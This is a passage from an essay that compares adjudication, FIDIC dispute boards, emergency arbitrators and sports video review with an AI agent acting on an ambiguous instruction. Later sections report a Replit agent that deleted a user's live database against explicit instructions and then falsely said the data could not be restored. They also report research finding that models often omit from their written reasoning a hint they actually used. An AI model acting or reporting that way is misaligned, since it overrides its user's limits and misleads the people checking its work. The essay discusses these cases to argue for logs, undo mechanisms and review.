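Objections based on jurisdiction and unfairness each succeeded in roughly a quarter of the cases where the loser raised them. These were disputes the loser thought worth fighting in court. There were about 17 such judgments a year, while nominating bodies received 2,264 referrals in the year to April 2024. Most losers either paid or settled, so the share of all decisions that a court would enforce is probably well above 77 per cent. The judgments also leave out many smaller claims. The court sent 58 enforcement claims to a county court in the year to September 2023.

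### Ireland's first refusals

Ireland's Construction Contracts Act 2013 provides for statutory adjudication. The High Court had never refused to enforce an adjudicator's decision until 2025, when it refused twice, according to *Construction Contracts Statutory Adjudication*, a review by the law firm Philip Lee.

In March 2025 a contractor called Tenderbids asked the court to enforce an adjudicator's award of about €1.5 million. Addleshaw Goddard's *Adjudicator's decision struck down* (2025) explains that Tenderbids had emailed the notice that began the adjudication. The contract required registered post, according to Beauchamps, another law firm. Mr Justice Garrett Simons held that the defective notice invalidated the whole adjudication.

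In September the same judge refused to enforce an adjudicator's decision in favour of a customer who had ordered a timber-frame structure for the site of a house. The High Court's judgment, *Albert Connaughton v Timber Frame Projects Ltd* (2025), describes adjudicators' decisions as "provisionally binding", but the Irish Act covers only payment disputes. According to Irish Legal News' *Adjudicator in construction dispute did not have jurisdiction to entertain claim*, the judge reasoned that whoever starts an adjudication must be claiming, or resisting a claim for, an amount that the contract provides for. This dispute didn't qualify, so the adjudicator had no power to decide it.

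Neither refusal depended on whether the adjudicator had reached the right answer. The email that cost one party €1.5 million mattered because a party facing an adjudication has only weeks to defend itself and needs to know where to look for the notice that starts that period. The refusals are also rare, given that Irish adjudicators issued 232 decisions over the five years to July 2025, by Philip Lee's count.

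### Winners who may be unable to repay

Courts can also uphold a decision but postpone payment, which is called a stay, as the Court of Appeal did for Bouygues. Fenwick Elliott's *Wimbledon Construction Company 2000 Limited v Derek Vago* lists the principles English judges use. They start from the position that the winner should be paid. They will usually grant a stay if the winner is in insolvent liquidation, and they may grant one if the winner probably couldn't repay the money after a trial.

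Judges have extended stays to two other situations. A subcontractor called Gosvenor won about £554,000, and the loser produced evidence that Gosvenor would dispose of the money so that nobody could recover it. The Court of Appeal accepted this kind of evidence as a reason for a stay, according to CMS Law-Now's *Court of Appeal endorses new ground for staying adjudication decisions* (2018). In a case that the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys describes, the loser couldn't pay any of the money without going into liquidation, so the judge stayed payment until the trial of the loser's own claim.

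Simple arithmetic shows why judges start by favouring the winner and why a liquidation changes their minds. Suppose an adjudicator orders an employer to pay a builder £300,000, and there is an 80 per cent chance the decision is right. Each company has a 10 per cent chance of failing before a court gives a final ruling, and a company that fails pays nothing.

If the employer pays now, it loses the money for good if the decision was wrong and the builder fails. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × £300,000, or £6,000. If the employer waits, the builder loses the money for good if the decision was right and the employer fails. That expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × £300,000, or £24,000. Paying now therefore has the lower expected loss unless the builder is more than four times as likely to fail as the employer.

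If the builder is already in liquidation, its chance of failing is 100 per cent, and the expected loss from paying now rises to £60,000. A stay then makes sense even though the builder probably won fairly. The calculation leaves out interest. It also leaves out the chance that the payment would keep a struggling builder in business, which is a further reason to pay a builder that hasn't yet failed.

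The *Bresco* litigation involved the same danger. The UK Supreme Court let an insolvent contractor's liquidators start an adjudication. Bresco claimed £219,000 in unpaid fees, plus lost profits, and the other company claimed £325,000 for replacing it. If the claims for fees and replacement costs succeeded but the one for lost profits failed, Bresco owed £106,000 overall. Paying Bresco the £219,000 first would have given that money to its other creditors. The court accepted that judges might refuse immediate enforcement here, but thought an adjudicator's decision would still help the liquidators work out the balance. Nazzini and Godhe explain that a company in liquidation can now get summary enforcement only if the claim against it has no substance, or if that claim is undisputed and the company is still owed a balance. In either case, the company must also give clear security for repayment.

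### Dispute boards and the Persero litigation

A party who wins before a FIDIC dispute board has a harder time getting paid. The board's power comes from a contract that sends later disputes to arbitration, so the winner can't normally go straight to a specialist court for summary judgment.

The 1999 contracts made this worse by leaving a gap in enforcement. They required both parties to comply promptly with the board's decision, even if one had given notice of dissatisfaction. If neither gave notice in time, the decision became final, and the winner could take a refusal to pay directly to arbitration. The contracts had no matching provision for a decision that was binding but not final, so a loser could give notice, keep the money and argue that the winner had no direct way to enforce the decision.

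This gap proved expensive in a dispute over a gas pipeline in Indonesia. In November 2008 a dispute board decided that the state gas company, PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero), owed the contractor, CRW, about 17.3 million US dollars. The gas company gave notice of dissatisfaction and didn't pay. CRW went to arbitration in Singapore, asked only for an order enforcing the board's decision, and obtained one in 2009. The Singapore High Court set the award aside, and in 2011 the Court of Appeal agreed, because the arbitrators had made a final award without considering whether the board was right.

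CRW started a second arbitration, this time asking the arbitrators to decide the whole dispute and to order payment in the meantime. They made the interim order in 2013, and the Court of Appeal upheld it in 2015 by two votes to one. By then, CRW had spent six and a half years establishing that it should be paid before the dispute was finally decided.

FIDIC's 2017 contracts closed the gap. If a party doesn't comply with a board's decision, whether or not it is final, the other can go to arbitration without a further notice or a period for settlement talks. The arbitrators can use a summary procedure to order compliance. A contractor can also suspend work if the employer's refusal to comply is a serious enough breach, which may get the employer to comply sooner than arbitration would.

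The winner still has to wait for a tribunal to form, and may then need a court in the employer's country to enforce the tribunal's order. Some courts hesitate to enforce an order that isn't final. A builder with a UK adjudicator's decision normally needs only one hearing to enforce it.

### Emergency arbitrators and referees

An emergency arbitrator's order has a similar weakness. The parties have promised to obey it, but whether a court will enforce it depends on the country. Singapore changed its arbitration law in 2012 to cover emergency arbitrators. England did so only in August 2025, when its courts gained the power to enforce an order that an emergency arbitrator makes after a party has disobeyed an earlier one.

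Even so, most parties seem to obey. The ICC's study recorded non-compliance with three of the 23 orders that granted applicants some relief, leaving aside orders about costs. It may have missed some cases, since a winner has no particular reason to report disobedience it has dealt with privately. But parties have good reason to obey, because they will soon have to explain any disobedience to the full tribunal, which decides the main case and can make them pay for any resulting harm.

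Referees rarely have to worry about enforcement, because most of their rulings take effect without anyone's cooperation. When a football referee awards a goal, the score changes and play continues even if the defenders disagree, and the referee can caution a player who argues. Sending a player off does require the player to leave, but the referee can refuse to restart the match until that happens and can abandon it if necessary.

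### Whether people should have to pay first

The main argument for making a quick ruling binding at once is that one party has to hold the money during the dispute, and that party can more easily wait. Before 1996, that was usually the employer. A builder with wages to pay on Friday might accept £120,000 for a £200,000 debt because it couldn't wait for a trial. Immediate payment removes the employer's advantage and lets work continue, which also helps an employer who would otherwise be left with a half-built hospital.

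Critics reply that the pressure has only moved to the other side. An employer who has paid £200,000 under a bad decision must find the money for a court case to get it back, and many will give up. The UK Supreme Court counts it as a success that most adjudicators' decisions end the dispute, because the parties get a quick and cheap answer. But if the decisions are often wrong, rulings that Parliament meant to be provisional have become final for anyone who can't afford to challenge them.

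The best defence of making a quick ruling binding is that one side has to bear the pressure in the meantime, and an independent person has at least looked at the evidence before deciding which. But this defence depends on adjudicators being right more often than wrong, which is probably true, although nobody has measured it.

Parties can also use adjudication tactically. A builder can spend months preparing a claim and file it just before Christmas, leaving the employer a few weeks to respond. In Ireland, the party that started the adjudication won outright in 59 per cent of decisions over five years and the other side in 18 per cent, with the rest split. Ambushes like this could explain the gap, but so could parties mostly referring claims they expect to win.

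"Smash-and-grab" claims attract the same criticism, because they depend on a missed deadline and not on the value of the work. One answer is that an employer can avoid such a claim by sending a notice on time. That is fair to ask of a developer with a contracts department, but it would be harsher on someone having a kitchen built, and the Act excludes most contracts with people who will live in the property. English judges have upheld these claims, but Mondaq's *Smash and grab adjudication dismissed by High Court* reports that the Irish High Court has dismissed one. A country can therefore make quick decisions binding without accepting this use of them.

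The UK approach seems justified for payment disputes. The loser can usually get the money back if the decision was wrong, and judges can stay enforcement when the loser probably couldn't. The argument would be much weaker if adjudicators ordered things that are hard to reverse, such as demolishing a building.

### When the reading is also the action

An employer who thinks an adjudication has gone badly wrong can refuse to pay, and a judge will then check whether the adjudicator had the power to decide and followed a fair procedure. The company that Tenderbids sued avoided paying €1.5 million this way.

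When an agent acts on its own reading of an instruction by deleting the folder on the shared drive, nobody else has to do anything, so nobody has a chance to refuse. The employee can't ask for a stay if she doesn't know about the deletion. A referee's decision to award a goal also takes effect without anyone's help, but the players see the referee make it.

The reasons for immediate payment don't carry over well either. Parliament wanted to stop employers from profiting by delay, but the agent and the employee are supposed to be on the same side, so the agent gains nothing at her expense by waiting until morning. Immediate action is easier to justify when waiting would hurt someone. An agent that handles a company's bills may have to decide tonight whether an unclear instruction covers an invoice, because the supplier will stop deliveries tomorrow.

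The office can restore the missing step by making the agent ask for approval before it deletes anything. This helps only if the employee reads the requests, and someone who has approved 40 sensible deletions may approve the next one without reading it.

Access controls don't depend on anyone paying attention. If the agent has no permission to delete signed contracts, the computer rejects the command however confident the agent is. But an access control is like the judge's test in *Bouygues*, because it checks whether the agent had authority and not whether it read the instruction correctly. If the agent has permission to delete old projects and is wrong about which ones are old, the command goes through. To guard against that mistake, the office needs something closer to a stay, such as a bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

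## Reopening a quick ruling

A bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days helps the employee only if she checks it within that time. People who lose a quick ruling also need time to object, and someone with the power to change the result. Their chances then depend largely on the standard of review, which is how sure a reviewer must be that a decision was wrong before changing it. Some reviewers ignore the first decision and start again, while others change it only if the mistake is beyond doubt.

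### Deciding the dispute again

The loser of a UK adjudication can ask a court or arbitrator to decide the whole dispute afresh. If the adjudicator allowed a contractor six extra weeks for a flood and the judge thinks the evidence supports two, the contractor gets two, even if six was a reasonable answer. A second adjudicator can't do the same, because under the 1998 Scheme an adjudicator must resign if another has already decided substantially the same dispute.

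Parliament didn't specify how or by when a party that had overpaid could recover its money, so in 2015 the UK Supreme Court implied a term into the parties' contract to allow it. An adjudicator had ordered Aspect, a surveying company, to pay the builder Higgins about £658,000, including interest, over an asbestos survey. Aspect paid in August 2009 and sued in 2012 to recover the money. The time limit for claims about the survey itself had passed by then, but the court gave Aspect six years from the date of payment. Higgins had claimed more than the adjudicator awarded, but it was too late to ask for the rest. Unless a winner starts its own claim in time, it can lose money if the other side reopens the dispute but can't gain any.

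The loser may also have to pay before it can try again. Nazzini and Godhe discuss a 2023 case in which a company started an adjudication about the true value of some work while a "smash-and-grab" claim against it was still under way. The judge held that the company should have paid first, even if the parties genuinely disagreed about whether its notice was valid. A later case eased the problem a little by letting a party put both claims to one adjudicator as alternative ways to claim the same sum.

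A party that loses before a FIDIC dispute board has only 28 days to give a notice of dissatisfaction, compared with the six years Aspect had. The notice must give reasons, but the arbitration isn't limited to them. Both sides can bring evidence and arguments that the board never heard, and the arbitrators have full power to revise its decision. They may also treat the decision as evidence, so they can still give weight to the views of three engineers who saw the leaking joints.

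The short deadline suits a project that is still under way, because both companies soon know whether they can rely on the board's answer. But it also encourages objections that the companies may never pursue. A contractor who is unsure about a decision has good reason to send a notice on day 27, since sending one takes little effort and keeps arbitration available.

Few disputes go further after an adjudication. Just over half of the respondents to the 2024 survey had seen none do so in the past year, and 13 per cent didn't know. If we leave out the don't-knows and give everyone else the midpoint of the range they chose, the average share of disputes going further is about 6 per cent. The estimate is crude, because a respondent with one case counts as much as one with 30.

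Even a dispute that reaches court may never get a second decision. Nazzini and Godhe cite official statistics showing that the parties settle 81 per cent of cases in the Technology and Construction Court before judgment. If adjudicated disputes settle at that rate, only about one adjudication in a hundred leads to a fresh ruling. Although the parties have a right to a complete rehearing, nearly all of them end up with the adjudicator's decision or a settlement based on it.

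### Changing an emergency order

A party can ask the emergency arbitrator to change or cancel an order until the ICC passes the case file to the full tribunal. After that, the tribunal decides. It can consider new evidence and reconsider whether the emergency arbitrator had the power to act.

According to the ICC, parties asked for changes only eight times in the first 80 cases, five times before the emergency arbitrator and three times before the tribunal. One request succeeded. An emergency arbitrator had ordered a company to make sure a project's permit was renewed, but it wasn't. The sole arbitrator who took over the case accepted that circumstances had changed and instead ordered the company to report on the steps it had taken.

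Counting only one success may be slightly too strict. The ICC also describes a tribunal that agreed to add legal costs after the emergency arbitrator had refused them, and an applicant that returned within weeks to request further measures and got some of them.

In another case, a company asked to change an order requiring it to put money into escrow, arguing that circumstances had changed and the matter was no longer urgent. The emergency arbitrator found no material change and made the company pay the other side's costs of responding, partly because it still hadn't fully complied with the original order.

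The ICC's task force thinks most orders will stand unless the objecting party can show that circumstances have changed. Under that test, a party can't reopen an order by repeating its first argument, so the 15-day procedure doesn't go on indefinitely. But if the arbitrator made a plain mistake about facts that haven't changed, the party it hurts may have to wait for the tribunal, which can order compensation if the applicant was wrong.

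Many cases never reach that stage. The parties settled 25 of the first 80 before a final award, and the task force thought the emergency order probably influenced at least 11 of those settlements. A company may prefer a deal to a long arbitration once an independent person has called its case weak. That can save both sides money, but the first impression then affects the result even though no one has tested it. The task force therefore advises emergency arbitrators not to give views on the main dispute unless the order requires them.

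### Deferring to the official on the field

Sports reviewers usually give the first decision more protection. Football's video officials may step in only for a "clear and obvious error", and baseball's replay officials need clear and convincing evidence to reverse a call on whether a runner was safe. American football's National Football League (NFL) long required "indisputable visual evidence".

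Under the NFL's replay rule, an official who thinks a call is very probably wrong must still let it stand if any doubt remains. If the official is 85 per cent sure that a player stepped out of bounds before scoring, the touchdown counts. After referees made some bad mistakes at the 2010 football World Cup, commentators wanted the sport to adopt both video replay and the NFL's rule. The American legal scholar Mitchell Berman argued against the rule in 2011, saying that its supporters had overlooked important reasons not to protect the original call and were probably relying on mistaken premises.

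Part of the rule's appeal may be psychological. Berman discusses loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain, and omission bias, the tendency to blame people more for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. Wrongly cancelling a touchdown feels worse than wrongly letting one stand, but the second mistake hurts the opposing team as much as the first hurts the scoring team.

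There are better arguments for deference. The official on the field may have seen something the cameras missed, and players may argue less with officials whose calls rarely change. Reviews also take time, and reviewers make mistakes of their own.

Suppose an official makes 1,000 calls, each with two possible answers, and gets 920 right, which is about how accurate football referees were before video review. A reviewer checks every call and gets 950 right. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer spots 76 of the official's 80 errors (95 per cent) and wrongly disagrees with 46 of the 920 correct calls (5 per cent). The reviewer is therefore right in 76 of their 122 disagreements, or 62 per cent.

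A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time would spot 72 errors but wrongly disagree with 92 correct calls. This reviewer would be right in only 44 per cent of disagreements, so reversing the official each time would make the results worse. Under these assumptions, a reviewer is right in most disagreements only if they are more accurate than the official.

In practice, the reviewer and the official often make the same mistakes, because a foul that is hard to see live may also be hard to see on video. If the 95 per cent reviewer shared 30 errors with the official, the reviewer would correct 50 errors and overturn 20 correct calls. The reviewer would be right in 71 per cent of disagreements but would miss far more of the official's mistakes than if their errors were independent.

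These figures support giving the official's call some weight, but they don't justify requiring certainty. The split below is invented, and it assumes that the more accurate reviewer can sort their 122 disagreements with the official by how clear the footage is.

| What the footage suggests | Disagreements | Reviewer right | Official right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call was wrong beyond doubt | 40 | 40 | 0 |
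| The call was probably wrong | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Unclear, but the reviewer leans against the call | 42 | 6 | 36 |

A reviewer who changed all 122 calls would leave 50 errors, and one who changed only the 40 calls that were wrong beyond doubt would leave 40 errors. The best policy is to change the calls in the first two groups, which leaves 20 errors. Under the NFL's standard, calls in the second group would stand even though three out of four are wrong. In the third group, the reviewer should defer to the official, who is probably right.

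### Adding the cost of stopping play

The calculation so far assumes that a review does no harm. *Optimal Real-Time Review Standards* (Mungan, 2025) adds the harm of interrupting the game, K. In its model, π is the video official's estimate of the chance that the referee was right. C is the harm of a wrong decision, which is the same whichever team it favours, because one team's undeserved gain is the other's undeserved loss.

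If the video official leaves the call alone, the expected cost is (1 − π) × C. If the official steps in and the referee changes the call, it is π × C + K. Stepping in is worthwhile if the saving is at least as large as the cost of the stoppage:

(1 − 2π) × C ≥ K

If stopping play does no harm, the video official should step in whenever the referee is more likely wrong than right. Suppose instead that a wrong decision does 10 units of harm and a stoppage does 2. If π is the probability that the referee is right, then 1 − 2π must be at least 0.2, so π can't be more than 0.4. The video official should therefore step in only if the call is at least 60 per cent likely to be wrong.

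The referee may look at the screen and keep the original decision. The model allows for this by multiplying the left-hand side by the chance that the referee changes the call. If that chance is one half, the threshold in the example rises to 70 per cent, because half the stoppages would achieve nothing.

Mungan takes this as a justification for football's "clear and obvious" standard, one that doesn't assume that referees see better than cameras or that their authority needs protection. But the model doesn't establish exactly where the threshold should be, and it offers little support for requiring near-certainty. With C still at 10 and a referee who always follows the advice, a 95 per cent threshold would make sense only if a stoppage did 9 units of harm, nearly as much as a wrong decision.

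Mungan argues that the video official should be more willing to step in when a goal follows a possible mistake, because the goal makes the mistake more serious. Suppose the referee misses a possible handball by a defender, and the defender's team runs to the other end and scores. Many fans would be especially reluctant to see a review cancel that goal, but in the model the goal lowers the threshold for stepping in. If C rises from 10 to 40 and the harm from the stoppage stays at 2, the threshold falls from 60 to 52.5 per cent.

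The two possible mistakes don't always do equal harm. Mungan applies the model to an imagined system that watches police officers' body cameras and warns them about unjustified stops. If calling off a justified stop did three times as much harm as continuing an unjustified one, the system should intervene only when the officer was at least 75 per cent likely to be wrong, even before counting the delay. For mistakes that do serious harm if left in place but are easy to reverse, the same reasoning gives a threshold well below 50 per cent.

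### Baseball's limited challenges

Since 2026, Major League Baseball has limited the number of reviews of ball and strike calls, and a review gives no weight to the umpire's view. The umpire still calls every pitch. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026), the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, but managers can't. Hawk-Eye cameras then measure where the ball crossed the middle of the plate, and that measurement replaces the umpire's call even if the difference is a fraction of an inch.

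Each team starts with two challenges. It keeps a challenge that succeeds and loses one that fails, so there is no limit on successful challenges. A team that has run out gets one more for each extra inning.

A player deciding whether to challenge a call has a problem like the emergency arbitrator's. The team gains the value of the call if the challenge succeeds, but loses the chance to use that challenge later if it fails. If the call is worth as much as a saved challenge, it is worth disputing when the player is more than 50 per cent sure. If it is worth three times as much, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, similarly told his players that "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have".

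The season's figures fit this reasoning. KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that 5,686 of 10,557 challenges succeeded. Players won 61 per cent of their challenges in the first three innings but only 40 per cent in the ninth, when a saved challenge has little value beyond that inning. By mid-June, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), ninth-inning challenges succeeded 36 per cent of the time when the team had two left and 46 per cent when it had one left.

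The 54 per cent success rate covers only challenged calls, so, like reversal rates in adjudication, it isn't an error rate. Three weeks into the season, players were challenging about 2.6 per cent of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. Out of every 1,000 calls, they challenged about 26 and won about 14, so the system reversed roughly 1.4 per cent of all calls.

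Players let some mistakes pass, so that figure isn't the error rate either. If umpires still missed one call in eleven, as they did in 2018, about 91 of those 1,000 calls would be wrong and challenges would correct 14 of them. The number of errors in 2026 is probably lower, and the league may have measured the 2018 calls against a slightly different zone. Baseball Savant now tracks wrong calls that a player could have challenged but didn't, which is better evidence of what the challenge system misses.

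Teams can also ask for an ordinary video review of other calls, where the umpire's decision does get some protection. KSL counts 1,294 such team challenges in 2026. Officials reversed 52.9 per cent of the calls, confirmed 18.8 per cent as correct, and let the other 28.4 per cent stand because the evidence wasn't clear enough either way. The standard of review mattered most in this last group, because under a more-likely-than-not test officials would have had to decide each call on the evidence, and might have reversed some.

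Keeping "confirmed" separate from "allowed to stand" is useful because the second label shows everyone that the call may have been wrong. Berman drew on a similar practice in American football to argue that criminal courts should have two kinds of acquittal. A user could make the same distinction when reviewing an agent's work. If she leaves a folder where the agent put it because she can't remember the project, she hasn't confirmed that the agent read her instruction correctly.

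### The Jordan Chiles case

At the Paris Olympics on 5 August 2024, the American gymnast Jordan Chiles finished fifth in the floor exercise with a score of 13.666. Her coach, Cecile Landi, asked the judges to look again at the difficulty of the routine. They added a tenth of a point, which moved Chiles ahead of the Romanian Ana Barbosu, who had 13.700, and Chiles received the bronze medal.

The rules gave Landi one minute to make the request. Romania complained to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which sets up a temporary panel at each Olympics to decide disputes within days. Sports arbitrators normally refuse to review judgments officials make during play, but this panel treated the one-minute limit as a fixed rule. On 10 August it ruled that Landi had been four seconds late and restored the original score. Chiles dropped back to fifth, and Barbosu received the medal in Bucharest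 the following week.

The panel relied on a timekeeping report that put the request at 64 seconds. In *Jordan Chiles Prevails in Challenge to Arbitration Ruling That Revoked Bronze Medal*, Chiles's lawyers at Gibson Dunn say the report showed when an official recorded the request, which could be later than when Landi spoke. They also say CAS made mistakes in notifying the parties, which left the American side with less than a day's notice of the case. The day after the ruling, they obtained footage from a crew filming a documentary about Chiles's teammate Simone Biles. It appeared to show Landi had spoken in time.

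CAS wouldn't consider the new evidence. It later explained that it "cannot reopen a closed procedure without the agreement of all Parties", as *'New evidence' gives Jordan Chiles a chance to secure the return* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports. Barbosu's side had no reason to agree. In September 2024 Chiles went to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which can set aside CAS awards on narrow grounds, including important evidence that a party couldn't have produced earlier.

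The Swiss judges partly annulled the award on 23 January 2026 but didn't give Chiles the medal. They sent the case back to CAS because the recording might lead it to a different result. CBS News' *Gymnast Jordan Chiles granted appeal in Olympic bronze medal ruling* describes the decision as highly unusual. Chiles's lawyers say the judges found the footage "conclusive", but the court's public statement says only that CAS "could consider" the request timely on that evidence.

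In September 2026, Field Level Media's *Jordan Chiles to resume competing, eyes 2028 Olympics* (2026) reported that Chiles was still awaiting a decision from CAS. *Spordikohtu abil olümpiamedali võitnud rumeenlannale määrati võistluskeeld*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, says the next hearing will probably take place in May 2027. If it does, reopening a ruling that took five days will have taken at least 33 months.

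Some of that delay comes from having no simple way to correct an emergency award. An ICC emergency arbitrator can change an order until the tribunal takes over. If the Olympic panel had kept a similar power for even a week, the same three arbitrators could have watched the footage while everyone still remembered the event. A short period for submitting evidence that a party couldn't reasonably have found in time would do little harm to finality, and it would have been much kinder to both gymnasts.

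### Inspecting and undoing an agent's work

An employee who finds a folder missing knows what she meant by her instructions, so she can decide the question afresh, as a judge does after an adjudication, without having to prove that the agent was wrong. But she has to find out what the agent did and have a way to reverse it.

Programming agents are relatively easy to inspect. At its launch in May 2025, OpenAI's Codex agent worked in an isolated environment and gave the user its proposed changes with command logs and test results. The user could read the changes before adding them to the real project. An agent that works directly on a live shared drive gives the employee no such preview, so its command log matters more.

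The log is also better evidence than the agent's own explanation. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI models questions with hints about the answer, then looked at cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of those cases. Newer models may report their reasoning more fully. If an agent writes that it deleted a folder because the project had finished, the employee should check in the log whether it ever opened a file that could have shown this.

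Undoing an action can be harder than finding it. Anthropic's Claude Code saves a checkpoint before it edits files, and the user can return the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2025, this covered changes the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not files it deleted, moved or copied with terminal commands. A user who knew only that Claude Code had a rewind function could easily assume it would restore a deleted folder.

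The office's storage system may let the employee recover a deleted file. Google Drive normally keeps deleted files for 30 days, and Microsoft's SharePoint keeps them for 93. But a file deleted from an ordinary Windows network drive usually bypasses the recycle bin, so the employee would need a backup or snapshot that an administrator had already set up. The agent should find out which kind of drive it is using before it treats deletion as reversible.

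Agents can also be wrong about whether an action is reversible. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite his instructions to make no changes. It told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. It would be worse if an agent deleted something because it wrongly assumed there was a copy.

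In 2024 Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEx, a system that pairs an AI agent's action with a way to reverse it where one exists. For example, it can roll back a change to a database or delete a message it has posted. Most emails can't be unsent, so GoEx also limits what the agent can do, to reduce the damage from mistakes it can't undo.

Most actions don't need that much protection. In its 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through its programming interface looked irreversible. Emailing a customer is one example. The estimate comes from an AI model's reading of the records, so it misses consequences that the records don't show. Even at that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions a day would take about two irreversible ones.

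When the employee can undo an action, she shouldn't wait for clear evidence that the agent was wrong. Given the harms in the earlier shared-drive example, she should restore a folder if there is more than about a 9 per cent chance that deleting it was a mistake.

The agent's choice gets harder to undo as other work builds on it. A colleague may have created a new folder with the same name, or sent a client a list based on the files that remained. Football officials can cancel a goal and restart play, but the employee would have to merge two versions of a folder or write to the client. She has more reason to look closely once others have relied on the choice, as officials do when a goal follows a missed handball, but by then she may be able to repair only part of the damage.

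### Deadlines and limits on objections

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people time to object to decisions that software often makes. When an online platform removes a user's post, it must normally give reasons, and all but the smallest platforms must let the user complain for free for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, so the platform can't rely on software alone. If someone frequently submits plainly unfounded complaints, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a time.

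An office could set up something similar for its agent. The agent would list the folders it had moved to the recoverable store, and the employee would have, say, 28 days to object before the system deleted them for good.

Timing would matter, as it did for Chiles. If the objection period starts when the agent acts, an employee who goes on a month's leave that evening will miss it. It should start when she has read the list or returned to work. Her objection should count from when she sends it, even if the help desk records it later. The system must also keep the files until someone has dealt with the objection. If she writes on day 27 and the system empties the store on day 28, she could lose the drawings because of a two-day backlog.

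Silence is also weaker evidence of consent in an office than under a FIDIC contract. Construction companies employ people to watch for deadlines and know the consequences of missing one. An employee who gets 200 messages a day may never open the agent's list. The agent should get explicit approval before permanently deleting folders that nobody could replace, however long people had to object.

A limit on objections makes little sense for the employee, since the instruction is hers and restoring a folder may take seconds. It could be useful when each objection takes up someone else's time. Suppose a shop uses an agent to decide refund requests and lets customers ask for a human reviewer. The shop could give each customer two requests for review and, as in baseball, take one away only if the reviewer agrees with the agent's decision. A customer who had successfully challenged five refusals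 could still challenge a sixth.

Baseball has advantages that the shop lacks. The player sees the pitch, and a camera settles the argument within seconds. A customer may not know enough about the refund policy to recognise a mistake, and the human reviewer can also be wrong. If the reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, one in ten customers with a sound objection would lose both the refund and a challenge. The shop would need reviewers clearly more accurate than the agent, or a way to return a challenge when the evidence was inconclusive.

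Neither the office nor the shop could learn the agent's error rate by counting successful objections. Suppose the agent moves 400 folders, and the employee objects to six and is right about five. Her successful objections cover just over 1 per cent of the folders. If she then checks 50 of the 400 at random and finds four that should have stayed, the agent's error rate is probably closer to 8 per cent, or about 32 folders. Baseball's cameras track every pitch, including the ones nobody challenges, but in the office someone has to pick folders at random and ask her about them.

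## Do these institutions resemble an AI's task more than courts do?

Writers who connect law with AI mostly compare AI systems to judges. Nobody seems to have published the argument that a dispute board or an emergency arbitrator is a better model for how an AI system reads an instruction. The nearest ideas come from sport. Boeglin's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) describes earlier writers as treating law like an umpire who calls a foul when an AI system misbehaves, and proposes that law could also be a coach the system learns from. The AI system is the player in both comparisons. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) has a footnote on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who discussed the scorer of a game, someone who applies the scoring rule without making it. These comparisons concern what guides a decision and have little to do with the conditions under which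 an official makes one.

### Scoring nine features

The table shows how closely each decider resembles the agent that has to clear the shared drive before 20:00, on a scale of 0 (little or no resemblance), 1 (partial) and 2 (close). "Court" means a full trial after the event. Time, evidence and provisional force count double because they are the main reasons for looking beyond courts.

| Feature | The AI agent | Court | Dispute board | Emergency arbitrator | Sports official |
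|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (double) | Decides in seconds, with two hours at most | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Evidence (double) | One sentence, plus any files it can open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Provisional force (double) | Its reading takes effect at once, and may be reversible | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge of the continuing work | Usually little | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Review | The employee can decide afresh if she notices | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
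| Neutrality | Works for one person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing both sides | Hears one person, and nobody objects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ruling or act | Carries out its own reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Number of decisions | Often hundreds a day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 24 | | 1 | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The scores are judgments, and a reader could reasonably change several of them by a point. The order stays the same without the double weights, when the totals are 1, 6, 8 and 11 out of 18. If the court gained a point on each of the three main features, its weighted score would be 7, still behind the dispute board. But a judge hearing an urgent injunction would score about the same as the emergency arbitrator, so the table compares procedures, regardless of who runs them.

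The referee's lead is misleading because the nine features describe the conditions of a decision but not the kind of question being decided. A referee mostly decides questions of fact, while the agent has to work out what "old" means without being told. The emergency arbitrator, who ranks second, often has to act on an unclear contract and is therefore a better guide to choosing a reading. The referee is more useful as a model for making many decisions that take effect immediately.

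### Time

Only the official decides on a timescale close to the agent's. An emergency arbitrator's 15 days is 180 times as long as the agent's two hours, and a dispute board's 84 days is about 1,000 times as long. Like the agent, though, these deciders all normally rule while the ruling can still change what happens. The Marks & Spencer judgment, by contrast, could only settle who kept the money.

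Boeglin's example of a gap has this kind of deadline. A user asks ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, while the town is hosting the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The best hotel with a vacancy costs 1,000 dollars, and an equally good one in neighbouring Indianapolis costs much less. The user may want to be near the race or may not know about it. A court could later decide whether the user had to pay for the room, but the user needs somewhere to stay before then. If the hotel allows free cancellation, the assistant can book the room and then ask, which keeps the user's options open as an emergency order would.

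Boeglin notes that ChatGPT currently asks for permission before consequential actions. He thinks this is sensible for now but won't last, because users can't always answer and an assistant that keeps asking isn't very useful. This is the best argument for studying institutions that decide quickly, because an agent that could always ask and wait would rarely need a method for deciding on its own.

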